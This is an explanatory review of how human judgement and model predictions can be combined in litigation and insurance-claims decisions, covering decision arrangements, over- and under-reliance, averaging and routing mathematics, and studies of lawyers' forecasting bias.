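# Combining model predictions with human judgement in litigation and claims decisions

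## Legal and claims decisions, and the ways a model can be added to them

Decisions in civil litigation and insurance claims depend on predictions. A cyclist injured by a car who is deciding whether to sue the driver has to guess how a court would rule and what it would award. The driver's insurer makes the same guess when it decides how much money to set aside and what to offer. Lawyers and claims staff have long made such guesses from experience. Many of them, along with judges and benefits agencies, now also have a computer model's estimate or recommendation. Testing how good the model is on its own doesn't establish whether the person and the model together do better than either alone.

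A claimant chooses whether to file suit and, later, whether to take an offer or go to trial. A judge decides whether to grant a judgment, sometimes on the papers alone. An insurer's adjuster (the employee who handles a claim) or an adjudicator at a benefits agency decides whether to pay a claim, reduce it, deny it or send it for investigation. Most of these decisions depend on an estimate of what the case is worth. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* that everyone in a lawsuit acts on a forecast of how it will end, including the litigation funder who pays for the case in return for a share of the proceeds. They add that these forecasts often seem poorly calibrated, meaning that events people call 80% likely do not happen 80% of the time.

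One reason is optimism bias, the tendency of parties and their lawyers to overrate their own side's prospects. It can block a settlement that would leave both sides better off. Suppose a win would bring the plaintiff $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. A plaintiff whose lawyer puts the chance of winning at 70% should refuse anything under $60,000. A defendant whose lawyer puts it at 40% should refuse to pay more than $50,000. So they go to trial and spend $20,000 between them, over a disagreement that a forecast they both believed might have removed. (This is a toy version of a 1984 model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, in which a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates differ by more than settling would save.)

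### Predictions, and judgements with no agreed answer

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law-review essay on the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, distinguishes predictive judgements, which have some sense of a right answer, from evaluative judgements, which measure a matter of degree or resolve a trade-off. Estimating how much a court will award is a predictive judgement, since the answer eventually becomes known, while deciding what would be fair is an evaluative one that may never have a definite answer.

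A researcher can compare an adjuster's and a model's forecasts of an award with the actual award, but when a judge and a model disagree about what justice requires, no later outcome will show which was right. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment that faced this problem. The researchers gave a large language model (a system that produces text in reply to text) cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and its formalism closely matched that of a group of students, whom most people would not think qualified to be judges. The researchers conclude that whether the model was the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on very old puzzles in jurisprudence.

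A question's type can also depend on who is asking it. An insurer can treat the question of how much to reduce the cyclist's award for her own carelessness as a forecast of what a court would take off. The judge who has to set the reduction can't treat it as a forecast, because a prediction of what judges usually do is information about her colleagues, who may be wrong.

Even properly predictive questions are hard to score. A forecast must use only information that was available before the outcome, and much published work doesn't meet this requirement. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review by Medvedeva and McBride, which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions really did so. Many of the others gave the model the text of the judgment, which includes the verdict. Some outcomes are never observed. Nobody learns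 who would have won a case that settles, and 34% of the 102,721 cases that Lera and colleagues sampled did settle. If an insurer pays a claim without investigating, it doesn't find out whether the claim was fraudulent (researchers call this the problem of selective labels). Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* that legal advice is difficult to evaluate even afterwards, since the most appropriate course can still end badly.

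### A number or a memo

Statistical models return a probability or an amount. Lera and colleagues built one that estimates, at every filing in a case, the probabilities that the plaintiff will win, that the plaintiff will lose, and that the case will settle. It uses 98 features of the record so far, including the type of court, the parties, the past results of the judge and law firms, and the outcomes of the most similar earlier cases. The comparison with earlier cases is the most predictive of these.

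A large language model can instead produce a written recommendation that summarises the file, proposes a result and gives reasons for it. The two kinds of output need different checks. Anyone with enough past cases can test whether a model's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. They can also average its forecast with someone else's, which they cannot do with a written recommendation. But a reader can look up the recommendation's citations and find the particular fact that is wrong, which a probability alone does not allow.

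Courts have tried to limit written model output to clerical work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a committee's advice to New York's judiciary that judges may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment, and should independently validate the output before relying on it. Koenecke and colleagues similarly distinguish legal tasks, such as research and drafting, from legal judgments, such as deciding liability. This distinction seems harder to maintain in practice, because a draft opinion has to favour one side.

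A system can also combine the two kinds of model. Lera and colleagues used a language model to read each filing and answer a fixed set of questions about it, then used the answers as inputs to their statistical model.

### One injury claim, six arrangements

Suppose the cyclist has a broken wrist and demands $90,000 from the driver's insurer. The adjuster has the medical bills and the police report, and a witness has told her by telephone that the cyclist had no lights on. Without the model, she would estimate the likely award at $50,000. The insurer's model, which its staff built from closed claims, predicts $70,000. No data field records the missing lights, so they are private information, meaning a relevant fact that the person has and the model lacks.

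In the *person first, model second* arrangement, the adjuster reads the file and enters $50,000 before she sees the model's estimate of $70,000. She can then revise her figure or keep it, and the insurer has a record of her judgement before the model could influence it. She may well keep her figure. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had some veterinary radiologists enter provisional diagnoses before seeing a model's, and those radiologists rarely changed their minds. In one variant of this arrangement, the model's estimate stays hidden until the adjuster asks for it.

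With *model first, person reviewing*, the claim arrives on the adjuster's screen with $70,000 already filled in, and she either approves that figure or overrides it (an override is any decision that departs from the model's recommendation). *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that people work faster and feel more confident this way. But the adjuster may never work out a figure of her own, and then she will take the missing lights into account only if something reminds her of them.

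*Both shown together* looks much the same on the screen as review, but she has to value the claim herself, with the $70,000 as one more piece of evidence, whereas a reviewer has to find a reason to object. The danger is anchoring, where a number someone has already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who saw the X-ray and the model's findings together agreed with the model more than those who had to commit to a judgement first, whether the model was right or wrong.

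In *averaging*, the adjuster and the model each produce a figure independently, and a formula combines them. A plain average gives $60,000. This method suits amounts and probabilities, but the adjuster cannot insist that the missing lights should outweigh everything in the model's data.

Under *routing*, the model decides the easy claims and passes the hard ones to a person. The insurer sets the confidence level above which the model's answer stands. This is appealing because a model's confident forecasts can be much more accurate than its forecasts overall. In Lera and colleagues' study, 61% of all the model's forecasts were correct, but 95–97% were correct among those that gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability. Most claims then get only one opinion, so any gain has to come from sending each claim to whichever party handles that sort better. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths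 in Decision-Making* (2022) calls this complementarity across instances, as opposed to complementarity within an instance, where both parties contribute to the same decision. The main weakness is that the model's confidence reflects only the data it has, so the cyclist's claim might look routine and be decided at $70,000 before anybody telephones the witness.

Some claims systems are designed so that software can approve a claim but only a person can deny it. US health insurers tend towards this arrangement. The NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a survey of 93 companies by state insurance regulators, found that 68% of those selling individual major medical cover were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorisations (an insurer's advance consent to treatment), and 12% to deny them. Some states require human review before a denial. Arizona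 requires a health care provider to review a claim independently before an insurer denies it, under a bill listed in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

In the last arrangement, *audit*, the insurer uses the model only after the adjuster has decided, so it cannot influence the original decision. The adjuster settles at $50,000 and closes the file. Each month the insurer runs its model over the closed files and flags those where the payment differs most from the model's estimate, and a supervisor reviews them. If the payment and the estimate are wrong in the same way, the file is not flagged and the mistake is missed. Even when a file is flagged, the cyclist may already have signed away her claim.

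Insurers freely combine these ways of using models, and their use differs by line of business. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) counted 44 home insurers using models for claims triage, the sorting of incoming claims, and only two using them to set settlement amounts. In an earlier survey of car insurers, 50 used them to set settlement amounts. These figures are a few years old.

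### Reliance, augmentation and complementarity

A person can misuse a model's advice in two ways. They can over-rely on it, following the model when it is wrong and they would have been right alone, or under-rely on it, rejecting the model when it is right and they are wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay or deny a claim, a small table can show the possibilities.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
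|---|---|---|
| **Person right at first** | They agree, and the decision is right | Keeping one's view is correct; switching is over-reliance |
| **Person wrong at first** | Switching is correct; keeping one's view is under-reliance | They agree, and the mistake usually stands |

Only the two cells where the person and the model disagree provide evidence about reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or already held the same opinion.

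Filling in the table also requires knowing the person's first view, which the person-first arrangement records. When the model's answer is on the screen from the start, researchers need a comparison group who worked without it, and even then they learn only about averages, not about any one decision. This is probably why 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) asked for a judgement before showing the advice. The review defines over-reliance more loosely, as any acceptance of incorrect advice, including by someone who would have been wrong anyway. Rates of over-reliance are not comparable between studies that define it differently.

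Automation bias, a possible cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine failed to flag. An adjuster who stops reading files that the fraud model hasn't marked has the bias, even in a month with no fraudulent claims. Over-reliance can also happen without it. If a model is right nine times in ten, and the adjuster is right less often and can't tell which of its answers are wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time, though she will still over-rely on it for some claims. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because she is merely complying, but an insurer that wants correct payments might reasonably not care about that distinction.

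Reliance describes single decisions, while augmentation and complementarity describe results over many. Augmentation means that the combination does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, means that it does better than both the person alone and the model alone. If a court would have awarded the cyclist $64,000, the adjuster's $50,000 is $14,000 too low and the model's $70,000 is $6,000 too high. Their average of $60,000 is only $4,000 too low, so it is more accurate than either. If the model had instead predicted $58,000, the average would be $54,000, which is $10,000 too low. That is better than the adjuster's figure but worse than the model's. If every claim went this way, the insurer would have augmentation without complementarity, and would have done better to use the model alone.

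Studies very often find that people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI in many kinds of work. The gain over people alone was about half a standard deviation, and the shortfall against the better of the two was about a third. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same researchers, found the same pattern for mostly older kinds of AI. Only 171 of the comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* had measured the AI alone, so fewer than one in ten could have detected complementarity, where the combination beats both. A paper that reports "AI improved lawyers' accuracy" has usually tested only augmentation, which is whether the combination beats people alone.

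The word "augment" can mislead in the insurance surveys. Gaffney reports that most claims-triage models "augment" human decisions, but the term describes how much of the deciding is left to people, not a measured improvement.

The adjuster also can't tell, while she is working on the cyclist's file, whether she and the model are achieving complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that this can be established only after the outcomes are known.

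### Why a second opinion has to be independent

In several of these arrangements, one judgement serves as a check on another, and it can correct a mistake only if it does not contain the same mistake.

Suppose an adjuster wants to know whether the driver ran a red light, and starts at even odds. The police report moves her to 75%, and the model's output is also 75%. If the model's figure comes from separate evidence, such as the timing records of the traffic signals, she should move to 90%, because odds of three to one multiplied by three to one are nine to one. If it comes from the same police report, she should stay at 75%, because moving to 90% would count the report twice.

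Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this error "correlation neglect". They define the model's value as an assistant as the value of the person's and the model's information together, minus the value of the person's information alone. This difference can be close to zero even for a very accurate model. If the person also double-counts information they share with the model, its advice can make their decisions worse than they would be without it.

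Besides shared evidence, an adjuster's estimate also loses independence if she sees the model's $70,000 figure before making it. Training data can have the same effect. If the insurer built its model from the amounts its own adjusters paid, and those adjusters habitually undervalued wrist injuries, the model will undervalue them too, and its agreement with her will look like confirmation. A model built from court awards would at least not inherit that bias.

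A second opinion can be independent of a model and still usually agree with it. In the experiment reported in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people could ask for another opinion on top of a model's advice. Over-reliance on the model fell without any rise in under-reliance, but only when the extra opinions mostly agreed with the model. The researchers conjecture that people asked more often on the tasks where the model was wrong, and that those were the tasks where the extra opinions disagreed with it.

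## Theory: when a combination can beat both the person and the model

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that augmentation, or beating the person alone, is easy when the model is more accurate, because the person only has to accept its answer every time. Complementarity, or beating both the person and the model, is harder because the person has to contribute something the model lacks, and the method of combining them has to preserve it. When the decision is an amount of money, an average can beat both because a guess that is too high and one that is too low partly cancel. Errors can't cancel this way in a choice between "pay" and "deny", so those decisions need a way of telling whether the person or the model is right.

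### Averaging two valuations

Suppose a claimant's lawyer and a model each value the same run of cases, and her firm later compares their figures with the awards. A party's bias, b, is its average error, and its spread, s, is the standard deviation of its errors around that average. The correlation, r, measures how closely the two parties' errors move together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they move in step. The usual score is the mean squared error, where lower is better. One party alone scores b² + s². The equal-weight average of the two scores

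((b₁ + b₂)/2)² + (s₁² + s₂² + 2r·s₁·s₂)/4

If a lawyer values cases $20,000 too high on average, with a spread of $30,000, her score in thousands of dollars is 400 + 900 = 1,300. A model with no bias and the same spread scores 900. If r is 0.2, the average of the two has a bias of 10, which adds 100, and the second term is (900 + 900 + 360)/4 = 540. The total is 640, which is better than the lawyer's or the model's score. If r is 0.8, the second term rises to 810 and the total to 910, so the firm would do slightly better with the model alone. The average and the model score the same when the correlation is about 0.78.

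The lawyer's optimism is a major reason the average can do worse than the model here. If the firm knows from her record that her valuations run 20 too high, it can subtract 20 before averaging. The average then scores 810 and beats the model even at r = 0.8. Averaging the estimates of two unbiased valuers with equal spreads always improves on either one alone, unless their errors are perfectly correlated.

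Measured correlations between people's errors and models' errors vary widely. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, but only 0.22 on the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered these to 0.50 and −0.34. On the survey experiments, this prompt made the model alone less accurate (its mean squared error rose from 0.029 to 0.035) but made the combination of person and model slightly more accurate. None of the other prompts tested made the correlation negative.

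### How the weights should change

Equal weights waste information when one party is clearly better. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, credits Bates and Granger with finding the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For two unbiased valuers, the lawyer's weight should be

(s₂² − r·s₁·s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

where s₁ is her spread and s₂ is the model's. Suppose a new version of the model has a spread of 20, the lawyer's is still 30 with her bias removed, and r is 0.2. Her weight should be 26%. The combination then scores 326, against 385 for the equal-weight average and 400 for the model alone. Her weight falls further as the model improves or as their errors become more alike, and in this example it reaches zero when r is two-thirds. Beyond that it is negative, which would mean moving the estimate away from whatever she says.

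With the right weights, the combination's error variance is never greater than that of the person or the model, whichever is more accurate. But a firm has to estimate the weights from past cases, and estimated weights often do worse than equal ones. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites Smith and Wallis's explanation that when the best weights are close to equal, the error in estimating them can outweigh their advantage over equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites similar work by Elliott, who found that even the largest possible gain is often too small to offset that error. A firm with forty closed cases should probably start with a simple average, and use unequal weights only if the person or the model is much more accurate than the other.

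### When a reviewer improves on the model

For pay-or-deny decisions, let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. She improves on the model only if

c(1 − a) > h·a

If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 claims, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its 100 errors adds 40 correct decisions. If she also overrides 5% of its 900 correct outputs, she loses 45, and the insurer ends up with 895 correct decisions instead of 900.

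The better the model, the fewer mistaken overrides she can afford. The table keeps c at 40%.

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 claims | Share of correct outputs she can override before the benefit is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% |

If the model is more accurate than the person, a reviewer who passes this test makes more accurate final decisions than she or the model would alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved a general version in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If any answer the person and the model agree on becomes the final decision, complementarity requires that the person's overrides fix more errors than they create. If the person is more accurate, the test applies instead to the cases where she gives up her own answer for the model's.

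Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of medical diagnoses in which clinicians gave an answer, saw a model's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the model's. In one of these three, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with a tool that was right 73% of the time. By the paper's counts, they corrected 42% of its errors and overrode 5.5% of its correct answers, almost the same rates as the reviewer in the claims example. Their final decisions were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% on their own. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of their model's errors but also overrode 20% of its correct answers, and their final accuracy was 77%, below the model's 80%.

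In all four studies where the combination failed to beat both the person and the model, the model was the stronger party. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that strong models suppress people's corrections. Their counts don't fit that explanation very well. Across the four studies, clinicians kept a wrong answer 1,339 times when the model was right, and gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one only 169 times, so the problem was mostly under-reliance. A stronger model also leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, which could explain much of the pattern even if people were just as vigilant.

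### Passing selected cases to a person

A routing rule, also called a deferral rule, leaves the cases the model probably has right to the model and sends the rest to a person, which avoids most mistaken overrides. Compared with using the model alone, overall accuracy changes by the share of cases sent to the person, multiplied by the difference between her accuracy and the model's on those cases. The combination can therefore beat the model even if the person is less accurate overall, as long as she is more accurate on the cases she receives.

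*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested such a rule on 1,918 factual sentences written by an AI system. The model checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences and people on 80.6%. When people decided the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or less, and the model decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. People were also less accurate than usual on those 280 sentences, at 71.3%, but they still did better than the model, which was right on 60.5%.

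The rule worked because the model's confidence was low where its accuracy was low. If the rule had given people 280 sentences chosen at random, they would have been about seven percentage points less accurate than the model on them, and overall accuracy would have dropped to roughly 86.7%. The published gain may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers picked one of the best cut-offs after seeing the results. The human answers were also majority votes among several raters, who individually averaged only 75.1% accuracy, so an insurer that sends each difficult file to one adjuster should expect a smaller gain.

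Developers can also train a model to defer to people, using records of where they do better than the model. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by De Toni and colleagues that achieving complementarity by deferral is, in general, computationally infeasible, so real systems must use approximations.

### What the person can add, and what noise takes away

All these methods need a person who is sometimes right where the model is wrong. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace such differences to information and capability, meaning that the person either has facts the model lacks or processes the same facts differently. In one of their experiments, people valued houses with a model's help and had a photograph of each house, which the model did not. The combined valuations were more accurate than those of the people alone or the model alone.

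The standard example of private information comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows the man has just broken his leg should overrule it. The adjuster who has heard about the cyclist's missing lights is in the same position. Facts this decisive are uncommon, though, and a reviewer who thinks they have found one in every third file will have a high h.

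*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes both the advantage and the drawback of human judgement in one framework for judges who assess criminal defendants. The model predicts from recorded facts, X. The judge knows X as well as unrecorded facts, U, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo, but her prediction also contains noise, ε, from things like fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. The framework separates U from ε, though in a courtroom it must be hard to tell whether a lowered head is remorse or demeanour.

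Noise in a person's judgement does less harm when her estimate is averaged with a model's than when she can override the model. If a lawyer values a case $10,000 lower because she is having a bad morning, a simple average of her figure and the model's falls by only $5,000. If she overrides the model, the valuation her client relies on falls by the full $10,000.

Two weak signals can be far more useful together than either is alone. Suppose one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the adjuster and the model each flag 70% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest ones. Because honest claims are so common, one flag raises the probability of fraud to only 6.5%. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%, enough to justify an investigation. Amin and colleagues give these figures for a rare disease. If both flags always come from the same odd invoice, the second adds no information and the probability stays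 at 6.5%.

Amin and colleagues also calculated how much overlap it takes for correlation neglect to do harm. They define overlap as the share of the model's information that the person already has. Even a weak model improves her decisions when the overlap is less than half, but a weak model makes them worse when it is more than half. In one version of their model, her own evidence is as informative as what everybody knew beforehand. If the overlap is then two-thirds, the combination beats both parties only while the model's precision (one divided by its squared spread) is between about 0.67 and 1.1 times hers. Below that range the person does best alone, and above it the model does. When the overlap is more than three-quarters, the combination never beats both. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would not face these limits.

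### Combining confidence

A lawyer who gives a client a 55% chance of winning and one who gives a 95% chance are both predicting a win, but Bayesian combination also uses the difference in their confidence. It treats the person's and the model's stated confidence as evidence, gives each more weight if it has been a good guide in the past, and allows for any correlation between the two.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a rule of this kind and tested it on 4,800 distorted photographs that 145 people and five image-recognition networks had labelled. The correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, around 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. The researchers compared a mixed pair with two people and with two networks, rather than with a person or a network alone. An insurer faces the same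 choice when it has already decided to pay for a second opinion and could get it from another adjuster or from a model. A network that was less accurate than the person could still be a better partner than a second person, but the mixed pair beat both alternatives only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a simpler rule based on logistic regression. In a lawsuit, the person's confidence and the model's confidence would each count as positive for a predicted win and negative for a predicted loss. The rule would multiply each confidence value by a weight learned from past cases, add the results and convert the total into a probability of winning.

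In one test of combining human and model judgements, neuroscientists and language models had to pick the real summary of a study over one with altered results. The models did better than the people, yet adding a person improved every team of models. When the researchers used only the answers, without the confidence ratings, adding a person no longer reliably helped. They had left out the strongest models because a person may have nothing to add to a far better model.

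### What theory can guarantee

Both of these rules learn from past cases how the person's and the model's answers relate to each other and to the truth. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) showed in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* why good calibration is not enough without such knowledge. Any fixed rule that turns the two calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no will, in some situation, do worse than the less accurate of the person and the model, unless it practically always follows the same one.

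An invented set of 150 claims shows how this can happen.

| Lawyer's chance of a win | Model's chance of a win | Claims | Claims won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 30% | 70 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 20 | 0 |

A lawyer and a model each forecast the same 150 claims, and both are perfectly calibrated. The lawyer gives 50 claims a 60% chance of success, of which 30 succeed, and the other 100 a 30% chance, of which 30 succeed. The model's totals are the same, but its forecasts differ from hers on 60 claims. If each predicts the likelier outcome, each is right on 100 claims. If the firm instead follows whichever is more confident, it predicts a loss whenever they disagree, because 30% is further from even odds than 60%. It is wrong all 60 times and gets only 70 claims right overall. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result. But a firm that knew how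 often claims succeed for each pair of forecasts could get all 150 right by predicting a win exactly when the two disagree, since those claims all succeed and the rest all fail.

The numbers are contrived, and the theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee, not what usually happens. The theorem also allows one safe arrangement, in which one party decides and the other overrides only when certain. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that confidence may be misplaced in exactly the cases where the two disagree. An adjuster who overrides a model only when the policy has plainly lapsed comes close to the required certainty.

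Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, looked at how errors are spread over different types of case. They proved that complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the person has the same weight on every type. The second result seems to contradict the averaging formula, but it assumes that the combination's error on each type lies between the two parties' errors. This assumption prevents high and low guesses from cancelling out, which is how averaging reduces error. The results therefore apply better to decisions that end with one party's answer than to valuations.

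Under that assumption, and if the model is the better party on average, the combination beats both when

(H − A)·E[w] < Cov(w, a − h)

Here H and A are the person's and the model's average errors, h and a are their errors on a particular type of case, and w is the person's weight on that type. The person's weight has to rise on the types of case where she has the advantage, by enough to make up for her being worse overall. In one of their examples, the person's error is 1.15 and the model's is 0.2 on half the cases, and on the rest the person's is 0.35 and the model's is 0.8. If the person's weight is 0.25 on the first half and 0.75 on the second, the combination's average error is 0.45, compared with 0.75 for the person and 0.5 for the model.

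On the cases the person judges well, the combination raises the error from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues proved that whenever a combination beats both the person and the model, at least one type of case does no better than it did with the person alone. If those cases come mainly from one group of claimants, that group may be getting less accurate decisions so that everyone else's can improve.

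These conditions also assume that somebody knows how good the model is. Byun and Wilder asked when a person who doesn't know can still be sure of doing better with the model than alone. This is only augmentation, which doesn't require beating the model as well. If her errors and the model's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, she needs only a minimum level of confidence that the model's output tracks the truth. If they are positively correlated, the model has to be more informative, or her own judgement noisier, in proportion to the correlation.

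### Unequal costs, missing outcomes and falling effort

The override condition counts every mistake equally. The reviewer who gained 40 claims and lost 45 made the total worse, but her 40 corrections may have reversed wrongful denials, while her 45 mistakes were payments that the insurer could have refused. If a wrongful denial does twice as much harm as an unnecessary payment, her corrections outweigh her mistakes by 80 to 45. Averages have the same problem. *Forecast combinations* cites work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights depend strongly on how unequal the harms of over- and underestimating are. An insurer and a claimant will not agree on how harmful each error is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly regard the cut-off between "high risk" and "low risk" as a normative choice that data can't settle.

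Selective labels also make c, h and r hard to measure. If a reviewer overrides a model's recommendation to pay and the claimant doesn't appeal the denial, her override may be recorded as a success even if it was wrong. Researchers who measure judges' overrides of risk scores have a similar problem with defendants who stay in jail.

Keeping c at 40% in the override table as the model improves is also optimistic. At 90% accuracy, the reviewer reads 25 files for every error she corrects, and at 99% she reads 250. She may well start to skim, and researchers have tested this effect in the laboratory. If she corrected only 10% of the errors of a 95% model, she would fix five claims in every 1,000, and five mistaken overrides among the 950 correct outputs would cancel that gain.

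## Forecasts by lawyers and by models, scored against outcomes

Researchers have measured only some of the quantities in the averaging formula. They have studied lawyers' bias in some detail and the spread of claims staff's estimates a little. Complementarity depends on how closely lawyers' errors correlate with a legal model's, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### How well lawyers forecast their own cases

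Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked litigators across the US to choose a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of doing at least that well. After the cases ended, the researchers telephoned the lawyers and compared 481 results with these minimums. On average, the lawyers had estimated a 64% chance of reaching their minimum, but only 56% did.

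That average understates the problem, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. The least confident lawyers gave themselves a 27% chance on average and succeeded 48% of the time. Lawyers who said between 46% and 65% were about right. Above that range they were overconfident, and the highly confident civil lawyers, who averaged 81%, succeeded only 63% of the time. They were 54 points more confident than the least confident group but succeeded only about 15 points more often. Extending a straight line through those figures, a lawyer's forecast of 90% would correspond to a success rate of roughly 65%.

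In civil cases, nearly all the optimism was on one side. Plaintiffs' lawyers expected to succeed 65% of the time and did so 52% of the time, while defence lawyers also expected 65% and achieved 63%. If a claimant's firm averaged its lawyers' forecasts with those of an unbiased model, it would halve a bias of about 13 points. An insurer's defence lawyers would have little bias to remove. (The goals were not pure forecasts, though, since each lawyer decided how ambitious to be and then worked to bring the result about.)

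Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than the rest. The follow-up interviews suggest that some lawyers remembered failures as successes, which would make it hard to learn from them. About 66% of the lawyers said they had met their goal, when only 57% had, and two-thirds of those who had missed it were pleased with the result. A firm that wrote down each forecast when the lawyer made it would avoid this problem, and would also have the records it needs to weight the lawyer's forecasts against a model's.

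Mistakes in rejecting settlement offers cost defendants more than plaintiffs. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) studied 2,054 California civil cases that went to a judge, jury or arbitrator after settlement talks failed. They counted a "decision error" whenever a party did no better than the last offer it had refused.

| | Plaintiffs | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a decision error | 61.2% | 24.3% |
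| Average cost of an error | $43,100 | $1,140,000 |

Neither side made an error in 14.5% of the cases. Kiser and colleagues also review three earlier samples of California verdicts, in which the error rates were similar, at 56% to 65% for plaintiffs and 23% to 26% for defendants.

A decision error can follow from a good decision. A plaintiff with a 30% chance of winning $1 million is right to refuse $100,000, even though she has a 70% chance of getting nothing. The averages published by Kiser and colleagues allow a rough check on whether the refusals were bad bets. They imply a mean award of about $536,000 across all the cases, between a mean final offer of $112,000 and a mean final demand of $667,000. Before legal costs, then, plaintiffs as a group did better than if they had accepted the final offers, and defendants as a group did better than if they had met the final demands. But most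 plaintiffs lost a little by refusing, and a minority of defendants lost a lot.

A model that forecasts only who will win would not have helped those defendants, who needed a forecast of how large the award might be. Models have the fewest past cases to learn from when awards are very large. The error rates also come entirely from cases that failed to settle, so they are probably higher than the rates for lawyers in general, since some of those disputes would have settled if the forecasts had been better.

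### Taking a side is enough to cause the bias

These studies can't show that representing a client makes a lawyer optimistic, because lawyers have some choice of cases and may take the ones they already believe in. Experiments can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning participants to sides.

In the 1990s George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues ran a series of bargaining experiments, which Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) summarise in *Creating Convergence*. Students read the same file about a lawsuit, some as the plaintiff and some as the defendant, and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading it. The plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as the defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

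Those students played the parties in a dispute about facts. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested law students as advocates on a question of law. Over six semesters at two leading US law schools, 391 students worked in groups of three on a real insider-trading case, with one arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one acting as judge. They then predicted who would win in the Supreme Court. Half of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of those who had acted as judge.

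Most of the students had first seen the case less than an hour earlier. One class had learned their roles five days ahead, and the gap in that class was about the same size. People seem to become biased almost as soon as they learn their role, so a lawyer who seeks a second opinion a month into a case has probably been biased for weeks. An early forecast might avoid the bias only if she makes it before she knows which side she is on, which is usually difficult because lawyers tend to hear about a case from a client.

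### Why an outside number might do more than a warning

Babcock and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. In a new experiment, 49 pairs of MBA students negotiated over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, with legal fees of $5,000 a side for every five minutes they failed to agree. Before negotiating, the students in 23 of the pairs read a short warning that rulings often disappoint both sides, and listed the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's predictions was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others. Of the pairs that read the warning, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

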